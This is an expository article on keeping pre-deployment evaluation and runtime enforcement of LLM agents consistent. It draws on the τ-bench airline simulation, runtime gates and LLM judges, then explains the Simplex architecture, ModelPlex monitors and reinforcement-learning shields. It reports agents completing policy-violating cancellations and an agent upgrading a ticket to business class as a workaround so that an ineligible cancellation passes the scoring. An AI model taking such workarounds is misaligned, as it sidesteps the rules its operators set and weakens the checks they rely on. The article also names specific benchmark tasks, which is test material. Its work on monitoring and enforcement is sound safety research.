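# Keeping pre-deployment evaluation and runtime enforcement of AI agents consistent

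## What is checked before an AI agent is deployed, and what while it runs?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, which are functions that change a database, make a payment or run code. Companies already use such agents in customer service, software engineering and health care. Because the tools act on real records and money, developers check an agent at two points. In pre-deployment evaluation, they test the agent and use the results to decide whether to deploy it. Once the agent is running, another program can inspect each action before it takes effect and block those that break a rule, a process called runtime enforcement.

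Checks before deployment and checks at runtime both start from a requirement, a statement in ordinary language of what the agent must or must not do. Someone has to rewrite the requirement more precisely, as a specification, before an ordinary program can decide whether the agent met it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, divides the work into three stages: specification, verification (does the agent's behaviour satisfy the specification?) and enforcement (what happens if it does not?). Verification can take place before, during or after the agent acts, so the scheme does not require the tests and the runtime check to apply the same specification.

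### An agent, its tools and its trace

The language model only produces text. A surrounding program, which Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the agent harness, runs the tools. A tool call is text that names a function and gives its input values. When the model writes one, the harness runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next message or call. The ordered record of messages, calls and results is the trace. The trace is distinct from the outcome, since an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" at the end of a trace even though the airline's database holds no reservation.

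Airline service is a convenient example because researchers have a shared simulation of it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and gives an agent 50 tasks to handle. The agent has 13 tools, six of which write to the database. A second language model plays the customer. Most later work uses the successor, *τ²-bench*, which simulates the same kind of airline.

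The agent also receives a policy document. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reprints the airline's policy in full, and its rule on cancellations comes down to this:

allowed = no part flown AND (booked within the last 24 hours OR airline cancelled the flight OR business class OR (insured AND the insurance covers the reason))

Insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons. The agent must also ask why the customer wants to cancel, list the actions it will take and get an explicit yes. The `cancel_reservation` tool enforces none of these requirements, so if the agent calls it on a booking that fails the rule, the database still records a cancellation.

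One reservation in the simulation, OBUT9V, is an economy round trip from Houston to Denver. The customer booked it on 7 May without insurance, and the simulated date is 15 May. Suppose the flights are operating as planned, but the customer's plans have changed and they ask to cancel. The agent calls `get_user_details`, which returns a profile listing the customer's reservations. It then calls `get_reservation_details`, which returns the booking date, the cabin and the lack of insurance. The agent describes the cancellation, the customer confirms, and the agent calls `cancel_reservation`. The policy required the agent to refuse, and the facts it needed to determine this were in the trace before it made the last call.

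### The same cancellation, checked twice

A pre-deployment test uses a copy of the database, so a mistake does no harm. After the conversation ends, Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. They also search the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product, r = r_action × r_output. For OBUT9V, the database should have stayed unchanged, so the cancellation makes r_action zero and the agent fails. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) count 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where, as here, the agent should refuse.

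The comparison depends on an answer key that somebody wrote in advance for this customer. When there is no key, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to read a trace and return a verdict. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an episode much like the one above, in which the agent cancelled a reservation against policy. The episode failed the database comparison, but the LLM judge passed it; the conversation had ended politely and smoothly. The two methods often disagreed across Im's 2,160 episodes.

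At runtime, the check has to come earlier. To prevent the cancellation, it must reach a verdict before the commit, which is Im's term for the moment when a write executes and the data changes. A monitor is a program or model that reads the trace as it grows and gives a verdict. A gate is a monitor that can allow, block or replace an action before it takes effect. One reason to add a gate is that an agent can violate a policy even when the policy is in its instructions. In tests reported in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a frontier agent with the policy in its prompt still let violating calls run in 13–15% of threat episodes and turned down about 9% of legitimate requests.

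Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, put a gate between the agent and this same airline's database. A language model turned the policy document into 16 rules covering the six tools that write to the database. Each time the agent proposes a write, the gate looks up the current database and tests the call against the rules. For OBUT9V, it would find a booking nearly eight days old, in economy, without insurance, on a flight that the airline has not cancelled, and it would block the call. A blocked call never reaches the database, and the agent receives an error message with the rule and the reason.

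Zhang and colleagues recorded a live case in which a simulated customer asked to cancel a reservation that met none of the policy's conditions. The agent tried to cancel it, the gate blocked the call, and the agent then explained to the customer why no condition applied. Continuing the conversation was the system's fallback, meaning what it does after the gate rejects an action. The episode passed the test suite's own scoring.

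A gate can fail by letting a violating action through (a miss) or by stopping a permitted one (a false block). Either kind of error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. For example, a gate that refuses every write never misses, but it also keeps the agent from doing its job. Dantas and colleagues therefore mainly measure the safe success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes correctly without a violation.

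### The five parts of a check

Both checks classify the cancellation of OBUT9V as a violation, but they reach that verdict differently. To compare them, we can divide each check into its requirement, the evidence it uses, the procedure that turns evidence into a verdict, the threshold at which the verdict becomes "violation", and the response that follows.

| Part | Test suite | Gate | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
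| Requirement | The airline's policy, as the task's author applied it to one customer | The airline's policy, as 16 general rules | At the source |
| Evidence | Final database, the agent's messages, the answer key | Proposed call and current database | In part |
| Decision procedure | Comparison with the correct database | Rules applied to the call | No |
| Threshold | Exact match for each task, then a pass rate for release | One matching rule | No |
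| Response | A score that feeds the release decision | The call does not run; the agent gets an error message | No |

The first row is less safe than it looks, because the two checks used different versions of the same policy document. In the live case above, the refusal message listed four conditions that would have permitted a cancellation. The last was "insurance", but the message omitted the policy's requirement that the insurance cover the customer's reason for cancelling. That reason appears only in the conversation, which this gate does not read. Zhang and colleagues had also removed a rule against cancelling partly flown trips, after an audit showed that some of the benchmark's own reference solutions broke it.

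An experiment by Kang and colleagues shows how much the evidence matters. Their gate is a language model that reads the whole conversation as well as the proposed call. They removed the dialogue between customer and agent while keeping the model and the policy fixed. On tasks that called for a change to the database, none of 104 runs succeeded without the dialogue, compared with 26% when it was restored. Without the conversation, the gate could not tell whether the customer had consented, so it could not separate legitimate changes from violations. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that the value of checking a trace against a formal rule depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

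The thresholds in a test suite and a runtime gate differ in kind as well as in strictness. A test suite has one threshold for passing a single task and another for releasing the agent, which applies to an average result. Yao and colleagues proposed a demanding measure, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. A developer may reasonably release an agent that breaks the cancellation rule once in a thousand conversations, but in that one conversation the gate must still block or allow the particular call that would break the rule.

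The system's response to a broken rule affects how many forbidden actions the agent completes. Zhang and colleagues applied the same rules at the same point but varied the response. With no gate, the agent executed 26 rule-breaking writes in 100 episodes. The number fell to 8 when the system returned a forbidden call once with a warning but ran it if the agent repeated it, and to 0 when the system refused outright. Im compares three other responses to a failed verification: record the failure and let the write proceed, send the objection back for up to two new attempts, or, if those fail too, block the write and hand the customer to a human. Calling any of these "the cancellation check" identifies the rule but gives a customer little idea of what will happen.

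### When two checks are consistent

Two checks are consistent if they serve the same requirement and, whenever they give different verdicts on the same trace, known differences in their other parts can explain why.

Suppose a customer holds two reservations that can both be cancelled, and the agent cancels the wrong one. The gate allows the call because it breaks no rule. The test suite fails the agent because the answer key names the other reservation. The verdicts differ because the gate, unlike the test suite, has no record of what the customer was supposed to get. This pattern is common. For one of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, 38 of the 57 episodes with a wrongful write involved only wrong details inside a call of the right kind, such as the wrong flight or payment method.

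Conversely, a runtime gate can stop an episode that a test suite would pass. *LEANGUARD* (2026) sorts violating tool calls into five categories, one of which covers calls that are valid in themselves but come too early, such as cancelling a flight before looking up its details. A gate that tracks the order of calls would block the cancellation, but if the reservation turns out to be eligible, the final database is correct and the test suite passes the episode. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that full marks may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful episode, because the agent might have acted without the customer's explicit confirmation.

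The disagreement over task 7 of the airline benchmark is harder to explain away. The customer wants to cancel two reservations, one of which is not eligible. In a run that *Soteria* (2026) analyses, the agent upgraded that reservation to business class, which the policy always allows customers to cancel, and then cancelled both. The agent got full credit from the test suite. Under *Soteria*'s own specification, it committed two violations: it did not check that the flights were unflown, and it used the upgrade as a workaround that, on *Soteria*'s reading, the policy does not permit. In the version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues ran, the reference solution to task 7 makes the same upgrade, and their gate allows it.

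The skipped check, like the early cancellation, is a difference of evidence. The upgrade is not, because everyone could see it. The disagreement is over whether a customer may become eligible by paying for an upgrade, which the policy document does not settle. The benchmark has not always been the more permissive side, either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a task in which the expected answer was to refuse a flight change on a basic economy ticket. The model instead upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights, which was scored as a failure, though Anthropic defended the route as legitimate. Until the airline decides whether this is allowed, two checks that disagree about it are inconsistent, however good the code in each.

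Reporting that an agent faces "the same check" in testing and in service is therefore vague, because the phrase could mean that the two checks derive from one policy, run the same rules, or prompt the same judge with the same text. Some checks also cannot be used in both settings. A developer can run a gate's rules over recorded test traces, as Zhang and colleagues did, but cannot compare an agent's work for a live customer with an answer key, because no key exists.

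### The case for sameness and the case for difference

Certification is the decision, on stated evidence, that a particular system may go into service for a particular use; a company can certify its own product. The argument for applying the same rules in testing and at runtime is that this evidence should describe what the company will enforce. If the tests reward upgrade-then-cancel and the gate blocks it, the agent's pass rate includes successes that it cannot repeat in service. If the tests forbid the manoeuvre and the gate allows it, the certificate includes a restriction that the company does not enforce. Anthropic advises that the agent under evaluation should work roughly as the production agent does, and a gate that interrupts conversations with error messages is part of how the production agent works. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) applies a version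 of this idea by generating each test case once, with its expected behaviour, and using it for static validation, runtime monitoring and an LLM judge.

The argument for making the two checks different is that they have access to different facts and that independent checks catch each other's errors. The same researchers began their work after a cloud infrastructure management agent completed its tasks in production but departed from policy in ways that surfaced only at runtime, not in static validation. Anthropic compares the layers of evaluation to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the layers miss different errors. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which enforces its policies with logical rules, warns that a rule can return the same verdict every time and still be wrong, and recommends test scenarios from independent authors. If a developer generated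 the airline's tests from the gate's rules, the tests would also lack the clause about insurance, and both checks would allow a forbidden cancellation for an insured customer whose plans had merely changed.

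## How does the Simplex architecture tie a design-time proof to a runtime switch?

Control engineers, who write software for aircraft and factory equipment, had to connect advance checks to runtime checks long before LLM agents existed. Lui Sha and others developed one of their standard methods, the Simplex architecture, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. It belongs to a wider family of designs called runtime assurance. A complex controller that nobody has managed to verify normally runs the system, a simple controller with a safety proof stands by, and a decision module switches between them. Engineers calculate the switching rule from the proof, so nobody has to interpret the requirement a second time, which is how the airline's test suite and gate came to differ.

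### Using a controller that nobody can verify

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) begins with the complaint that factories were keeping outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. The usual protection against faults is to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority's output, but this makes upgrades harder. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the others outvote any improvement, and if they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new program makes the system fail.

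Sha and colleagues proposed judging a new controller by its effect on the plant (the machine or process under control). The new program may give quite different commands from the old one as long as the plant stays within its safety constraints. To demonstrate this, they balanced a rod upright under computer control and invited the audience to change the control program while it ran, inserting any bugs they liked. They reported that the changes could improve the balancing but never make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the same design to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

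Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation under Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with sorting. Engineers who have verified Bubble Sort, which is slow, can still use a faster, more complicated program that they cannot verify. A small verified component lets the fast program reorder the list but not add, change or delete items, and then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead.

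A quick test can show whether a list is sorted, but often not whether a control command, such as a particular rudder movement, is correct. Sha instead considers a command of unknown quality safe to carry out if the simple controller could still stabilise the system afterwards. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing originally wrote for the 747 and that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

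### The recoverable region and the switching rule

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller, if it takes over immediately, can still keep the system safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a car driving towards a wall one metre away at 20 m/s has not crashed yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

Sha and colleagues draw a related distinction between operational states, in which the plant does its work; mishap states, which involve damage or injury; and the hazardous states in between. For a system that moves in discrete steps, they suggest measuring the safety margin as the smallest number of hazardous states on the way to a mishap. A child-proof cap adds one such state because the user has to push it down before turning it. By this measure, the airline agent has no margin, since a single `cancel_reservation`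 call takes the database from correct to wrong.

At each decision, the module takes the current state and the complex controller's proposed action, and applies this rule:

if every state the system could reach before the next decision is in R, run the proposed action; otherwise, run the simple controller

Here R is the recoverable region, or as much of it as the engineers have verified. The safety argument is a short induction. The system starts in R. If the module accepts an action, it has checked that the next state is in R. If it rejects the action, the simple controller keeps the system in R. The argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller chose its action, so that controller can be a neural network, a buggy program or a person. In one of Sha's examples, it is a hospital patient who presses the button of a morphine pump.

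Before relying on this induction, engineers must establish offline that every state in R satisfies the safety requirement, that the simple controller keeps the system in R from any starting point there, and that the module's prediction includes every state the system could reach. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) state versions of these conditions as formal assumptions and add that the safety software must be operating within its stated limits.

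Sha also lists guarantees that the software needs. Faults in the complex program must not corrupt the simple one, the simple one must run on time, and it must work despite every fault the designers planned for. In the 1995 design, the complex program therefore communicates with other units through the safety unit. If it had an unguarded route to the machinery, the proof would not cover what happened along that route.

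### The braking example

Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. The complex controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the module decides every 0.1 s, and the simple controller brakes at 8 m/s². If the module allows one more period of full acceleration, the car covers

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m

and reaches 20.2 m/s. Braking to a standstill from that speed takes

20.2² / (2 × 8) ≈ 25.50 m

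The module may therefore accept full acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 27.5 m away. At any shorter distance, it must brake. This minimum distance depends on the length of the decision period as well as on the brakes. With a period of one second, the same calculation gives 51.25 m.

Suppose the road is wet and the tyres allow a deceleration of only 5 m/s². Braking from 20.2 m/s takes 40.8 m, so the module should act at 42.8 m. It still acts at 27.5 m because that distance is written into its code. In the worst case, the car begins to brake with 25.5 m left and hits the obstacle at about 12.4 m/s, or 45 km/h.

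The module works as designed and the proof is valid, but the proof assumes the car has more grip than it does. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha make the same point in *RSimplex* about physical failures, which can change a system's dynamics so that the original Simplex design no longer works. The designers could have assumed 5 m/s² from the start, but that would have caused false blocks, because on a dry road the module would take control 15.3 m earlier than necessary.

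### A delivery robot with a learned controller

An offline analysis can also be wrong if it leaves out situations that the system later meets. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a Simplex system for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of a planned path along a pavement. The complex controller is a neural network that learned to steer from recordings of other controllers' simulated drives. The simple controller drives at no more than 0.5 m/s and uses pure pursuit, a geometric method that steers towards a point on the path a fixed distance ahead.

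They estimated the recoverable region by simulating pure pursuit from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths, about 1.19 million runs in all, and recording how far the robot strayed and how long it took to settle back on the path. Within the region from which it recovered reliably, the largest deviation was 0.681 m. Since the robot can move 0.05 m in one decision period, they reduced the limit to 0.631 m and had the module switch when the robot's position and heading left this smaller region.

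The module also needs a rule for handing control back. Returning it at the first safe moment is risky, because switching rapidly between two controllers can destabilise a system even if each is stable alone. Jäger and colleagues therefore require a minimum period under the simple controller, called the dwell time, which they set to the longest recovery in their simulations, 12.45 s. After that, the neural network regains control if its next step would stay inside the region.

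They also stopped one network's training early so that it would drive badly and the switch would need to intervene. They ran each controller 30 times on each of two simulated tracks. The results on a square track with sharp corners were as follows:

| Controller | Largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained network in Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
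| Fully trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained network in Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Pure pursuit alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

With Simplex, both networks stayed within the 1 m limit, which neither did alone. But both Simplex systems deviated by more than 0.681 m, the worst case in the offline analysis. Jäger and colleagues attributed the 0.936 m deviation to the sharp corners, which created situations that their random paths had not covered. The robot stayed on the pavement because the 1 m limit happened to be large enough to cover the error.

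On this track, the fully trained network in Simplex added almost no benefit, since it was barely faster than pure pursuit alone and strayed further from the path. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to cautious switching conditions and the long dwell time. On a gently curving track, where little or no intervention from the module was needed, the same system averaged 0.543 m/s, compared with 0.498 m/s for pure pursuit.

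### ModelPlex checks whether the proof still applies

With both the wet road and the square track, the offline analysis did not match what the system encountered. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) assume some mismatch, since any model of a physical system deviates from the real world. Their method derives a monitor from the verified model to check whether the model permits the system's latest step.

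The model is a hybrid program, a short formal program that mixes discrete decisions with differential equations. For the car, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the acceleration. The discrete part of the program either brakes at 8 m/s² or, if the obstacle is far enough away, picks any acceleration between −8 and 2 m/s². The continuous part is the motion that follows, d′ = −v and v′ = a, for at most 0.1 s and only while the car is moving forwards. The program repeats these two parts any number of times. Deriving the monitor from this model takes four steps.

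1. Engineers prove a safety theorem offline. It has the form A → [α]P, which means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies A, then it satisfies P after every possible run of the program α. For the car, A is the condition that it can still stop in time (v² ≤ 16d), and P is the condition that it has not hit the obstacle.
2. They write a second formula with two copies of each variable, such as v for an earlier measurement and v⁺ for a later one. The formula is true if at least one run of α leads from the earlier values to the later ones.
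3. They simplify this formula with the rules of the logic. An assignment turns into a substitution, a choice between two actions turns into an "or", and a differential equation gives way to its solution where one exists. Only arithmetic remains. For the car's motion, it is v⁺ = v + at and d⁺ = d − vt − ½at², for some time t between 0 and 0.1 s.
4. At runtime, a program inserts the measured values. If the arithmetic holds, the step fits the model. If it doesn't, the system switches to its fallback.

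*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on safety rules for self-driving cars, explains why a positive verdict from the monitor means that the offline proof applies to the newly measured state. The proof covers every state that the model can reach from a permitted start, and the verdict shows that the measured state is one of them. Because each simplification is itself a proof step, nobody has to translate the model into monitor code by hand and risk getting it wrong.

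*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex monitors with those in Simplex. Engineers use both in the same way, but ModelPlex monitors come with a correctness proof and cover the whole model, including the physics. If the complex controller proposes to accelerate when the obstacle is 26 m away, the controller monitor rejects the command before it takes effect, as the Simplex module would. The physics monitor can only compare measurements with the model after the car has moved.

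That delay is serious on the wet road. The car starts to brake at 20.2 m/s, and under the model, its speed should be 19.4 m/s after 0.1 s. The sensor reads 19.7 m/s, so the monitor correctly reports that the proof no longer applies. By then the obstacle is 23.5 m away, the car needs 38.8 m to stop, and the fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² earlier in the drive would not have revealed the problem, because the car can brake at that rate on either a wet or a dry road.

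According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), a monitor detects a physical violation at the earliest possible moment, but recovery is guaranteed only in the model, and only for a fallback that steps in when the violation starts. ModelPlex therefore gives the car's operator a reliable warning that the certificate no longer holds. The warning can't make up the missing 15 m of road, but for the rest of the journey the operator can slow the car down or recalculate the switching distance with 5 m/s².

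Sensor error delays the warning further. The same work extends the method to imprecise measurements. The monitor then has to accept a step if any true values consistent with the readings could explain it. Suppose the speed sensor is accurate to 0.2 m/s, so the difference between two readings can be off by 0.4 m/s. After one period of braking, the speeds on wet and dry roads differ by only 0.3 m/s, so the monitor has to accept the step. After two periods they differ by 0.6 m/s, and the monitor can reject it.

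### Moving the proof to runtime, and writing the pattern into a standard

Classic Simplex needs a verified simple controller and a recoverable region that engineers have worked out in advance. They may have neither for a complicated system. The Black-Box Simplex architecture, which Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues published in 2022, moves this part of the verification to runtime.

Each time the complex controller proposes an action, the backup controller supplies a plan, which is a sequence of commands to follow that action. The plan starts from the state the action would lead to and should end in a state where the system can safely remain, such as a standstill. The decision module checks the action and the plan against a model of the dynamics. If they pass, the system carries out the action and stores the plan. If they fail, it follows the stored plan from the previous step, which has already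 passed the check.

The backup controller can therefore be unverified as well. If it is bad, its plans will fail the check and the complex controller will be switched out more often than necessary, but safety does not depend on the backup controller's quality. Safety does still depend on an accurate model of the dynamics. For the car, the module would simulate one period of acceleration followed by braking, and if the simulation used a braking rate of 8 m/s² on the wet road, the module would approve the same fatal action as before. The check also has to finish within the decision period, whereas classic Simplex does the heavy calculation beforehand.

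Aviation has an industry standard for this pattern, ASTM F3269. ASTM International first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. It describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex function with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and an input manager that supplies the data. Developers can then concentrate their assurance work on those parts.

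In an older example from Sha, an autopilot can be certified at Level A, the most demanding level for flight software, while the guidance system that sends it commands is too complex to be certified above Level C. The flight control system as a whole still has to meet Level A, so its designers must show that bad guidance cannot make the autopilot unsafe.

### Which parts of the two checks coincide

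In a Simplex system, the design-time proof and the runtime switch use the same formula for the requirement. They also use the same threshold, 27.5 m, which is derived in the proof, so the testing and operating teams cannot end up with different figures. The response is shared too, because the proof covers what happens after the brakes take over. A test suite that scores the airline agent without its gate does not cover what happens after the gate intervenes.

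Offline, engineers reason about every state in the model, while at runtime the module does arithmetic on one measured state and one proposed action. A theorem links the two, so if the module accepts an action and the car then crashes, either an assumption was false or the module has a bug. This is a much stronger form of consistency than deriving two programs from one policy document.

The proof covers only the switch and the simple controller, so it would hold for any complex controller. Tests of the complex controller matter for performance, as the delivery robot's speeds show, but the safety case does not use them. Pre-deployment evaluation of an LLM agent mostly tests the agent itself, which corresponds to the complex controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using both proofs and tests for vehicles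 and robots that use large AI models. Its runtime layer is a Simplex system that takes its monitors and constraints from formal verification but calibrates its thresholds with test results. Such thresholds are only as good as the coverage of the tests, and poor coverage was the delivery robot's problem on the square track.

A Simplex guarantee also covers only what its formula specifies. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty commands that kept its driving safe but made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted zones or waste its travel budget. A Simplex system that guarded only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission 44% of the time, the same as with no runtime assurance. With a monitor that also predicted mission progress, it completed its mission 73% of the time.

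### What the guarantee assumes

Sha and colleagues state as their main assumption that the plant's states are observable and controllable. Observability is harder than it sounds, because the decision module needs evidence that is good enough to act on and does not share the complex controller's faults.

Bansal and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and a verified detector using lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, stopped it for obstacles the network missed. When the experimenters made the network miss an obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the detector and in none with it. But because the detector had no information about lanes, it also braked for obstacles in the neighbouring lane, and the car finished its route in only 10% of those runs. When the detector used the network's lane estimates, the car finished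 in 70%, still without a collision.

Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified output like this. Bansal and colleagues prove that the exception is harmless if the borrowed function is independent of the function that the safety layer guards. Lane detection qualifies because obstacle detection does not depend on it. If the safety layer instead borrowed from a component that feeds the network's obstacle detector, one fault could stop both the network and the safety layer from detecting obstacles. The guarantee also requires working brakes and sensors, as well as stationary obstacles, and it does not cover cases where the lane estimates are wrong.

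The need for known dynamics is, in one respect, easier to meet for the airline agent than for a car. The gate can read the reservation and predict exactly what a cancellation will change, whereas a car's controller has to estimate friction. But the gate has no such model of the customer, and whether the cancellation is permitted also depends on the customer's wishes and consent. Shields, which apply a similar idea to learning agents, also depend on a model of the environment.

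The remaining assumption is that a safe fallback exists in every state the system is allowed to enter. Braking works for the car because a stationary car is safe in this example. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the 777 carries a second controller that can keep flying it. Stopping is also not a safe fallback for an airline agent that has cancelled a customer's old flight but not yet booked the new one, because the customer would be left without a flight.

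## How do shields apply a specification to a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It takes an action, observes the new state of its environment and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward.

A learning agent will try harmful actions because it doesn't yet know what they do, and a shield blocks those actions. Engineers specify what must never happen and how the environment can behave, and an algorithm works out from this which actions are safe in each state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, after some of them had developed it for other software.

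### From a specification to a set of allowed actions

The specification is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Its valve must also keep each new position for at least three seconds. The upper limit is G(level < 100), and the rule for closing the valve is

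G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

Both formulas are safety properties: any violation shows at a definite point in the trace, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

The algorithm also needs an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states that lists what can happen after each action. In the tank's abstraction, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. The abstraction leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn.

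The algorithm combines the specification and the abstraction into a safety game between the agent and the environment. The environment may pick any outcome that the abstraction lists, and the agent wins if play never reaches an unsafe state. The winning region, W, is the set of states from which the agent can always avoid the unsafe states, whatever the environment does. The shield then applies one rule:

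allowed actions in a state = all actions whose possible next states all lie in W

W serves the same purpose as the recoverable region in Simplex. However, the agent can choose any of the allowed actions, whereas Simplex switches to one fixed backup.

### Solving a small game by hand

Suppose an airline agent has to move a customer to a different flight, and the airline lets the agent hold a seat for a while before paying. The agent must never reach the unsafe state, Stranded, in which the customer has no ticket and the new flight is full.

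| State | Customer's situation | Actions and possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Booked | Old ticket, no seat held | cancel → Exposed; hold → Held or Booked; wait → Booked |
| Held | Old ticket, new seat held | exchange → Moved; wait → Held or Booked |
| Exposed | No ticket, new seat on sale | buy → Moved or Stranded; wait → Exposed or Stranded |
| Moved | New ticket | wait → Moved |
| Stranded | No ticket, new flight full | none |

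The algorithm for finding W starts with every state except Stranded. It then repeatedly removes any state where every action has a possible outcome outside the set, until there are no more such states to remove.

The first round removes Exposed, because both of its actions can end in Stranded. In the second round, "cancel" is no longer safe in Booked, but "hold" and "wait" still lead only to states in the set. Held and Moved also have safe actions, so no more states are removed, and W contains Booked, Held and Moved.

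The shield therefore blocks "cancel" in Booked, even though the Exposed state does not violate the specification and the agent could often buy the new seat in time. A gate that tested only the next state against the specification would allow the cancellation, after which no action would be safe. The shield also lets the agent wait forever, since the specification does not require the customer to reach the new flight.

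For the water tank, the same procedure runs on a game of 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the maximum rate could bring the level to 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the specification and block an action only if it could lead to a violation under the abstraction. The proof covers only environments that fit the abstraction. If the real environment does something the abstraction excludes, this counts as a win for the agent in the game, and the shield allows every action from then on. Engineers who want an alarm when this happens, like the one ModelPlex gives, have to add it.

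### Acting before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. The software toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements this as a mask that hides unsafe actions at every training step. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. It works even with a finished policy that does not account for the shield. For the rebooking agent, a preemptive shield would hide the cancellation tool in Booked, while a post-posed shield would intercept the call and might hold a seat instead.

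When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer has to decide what reward to assign to the action the agent proposed. If the agent receives the replacement's reward for the rejected action, it has no reason to stop proposing it. A penalty discourages the agent from proposing it, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still include unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

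The experiments tested shields in four kinds of simulation: robots in grid worlds, a car circling a block, the Atari submarine game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing its score. In the water tank, agents reached an optimal policy with or without a shield, but sooner with one. In one grid world, an agent given large penalties for unsafe actions instead of a shield never reached the full reward. The grid-world abstractions were exact, so those experiments could not test how a shield performs when its abstraction is wrong.

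### When some risk is unavoidable

If other agents move unpredictably, almost every action may carry some risk, and a shield that tolerates none may block nearly everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare risks. For each action a, a program computes p(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a. The shield allows the action if

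δ × p(a) ≤ p(safest available action)

With δ = 1, the agent may take only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0, it may take any action.

Jansen and colleagues tested this on *Pac-Man*, with a shield that looked ten steps ahead. Over 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% without the shield and 84% with it. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the figures were 1% and 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent never won, even with the shield, because looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to avoid being surrounded.

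It is tempting to read δ as a limit on the overall chance of a violation, but it isn't one. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give a short counterexample. An agent passes through three stages, the last of which carries an unavoidable 10% risk. At each of the first two, it may choose an action that adds a 10% risk of its own. Its total risk is then

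- 10% if it takes neither risky action
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% if it takes one
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 27.1% if it takes both.

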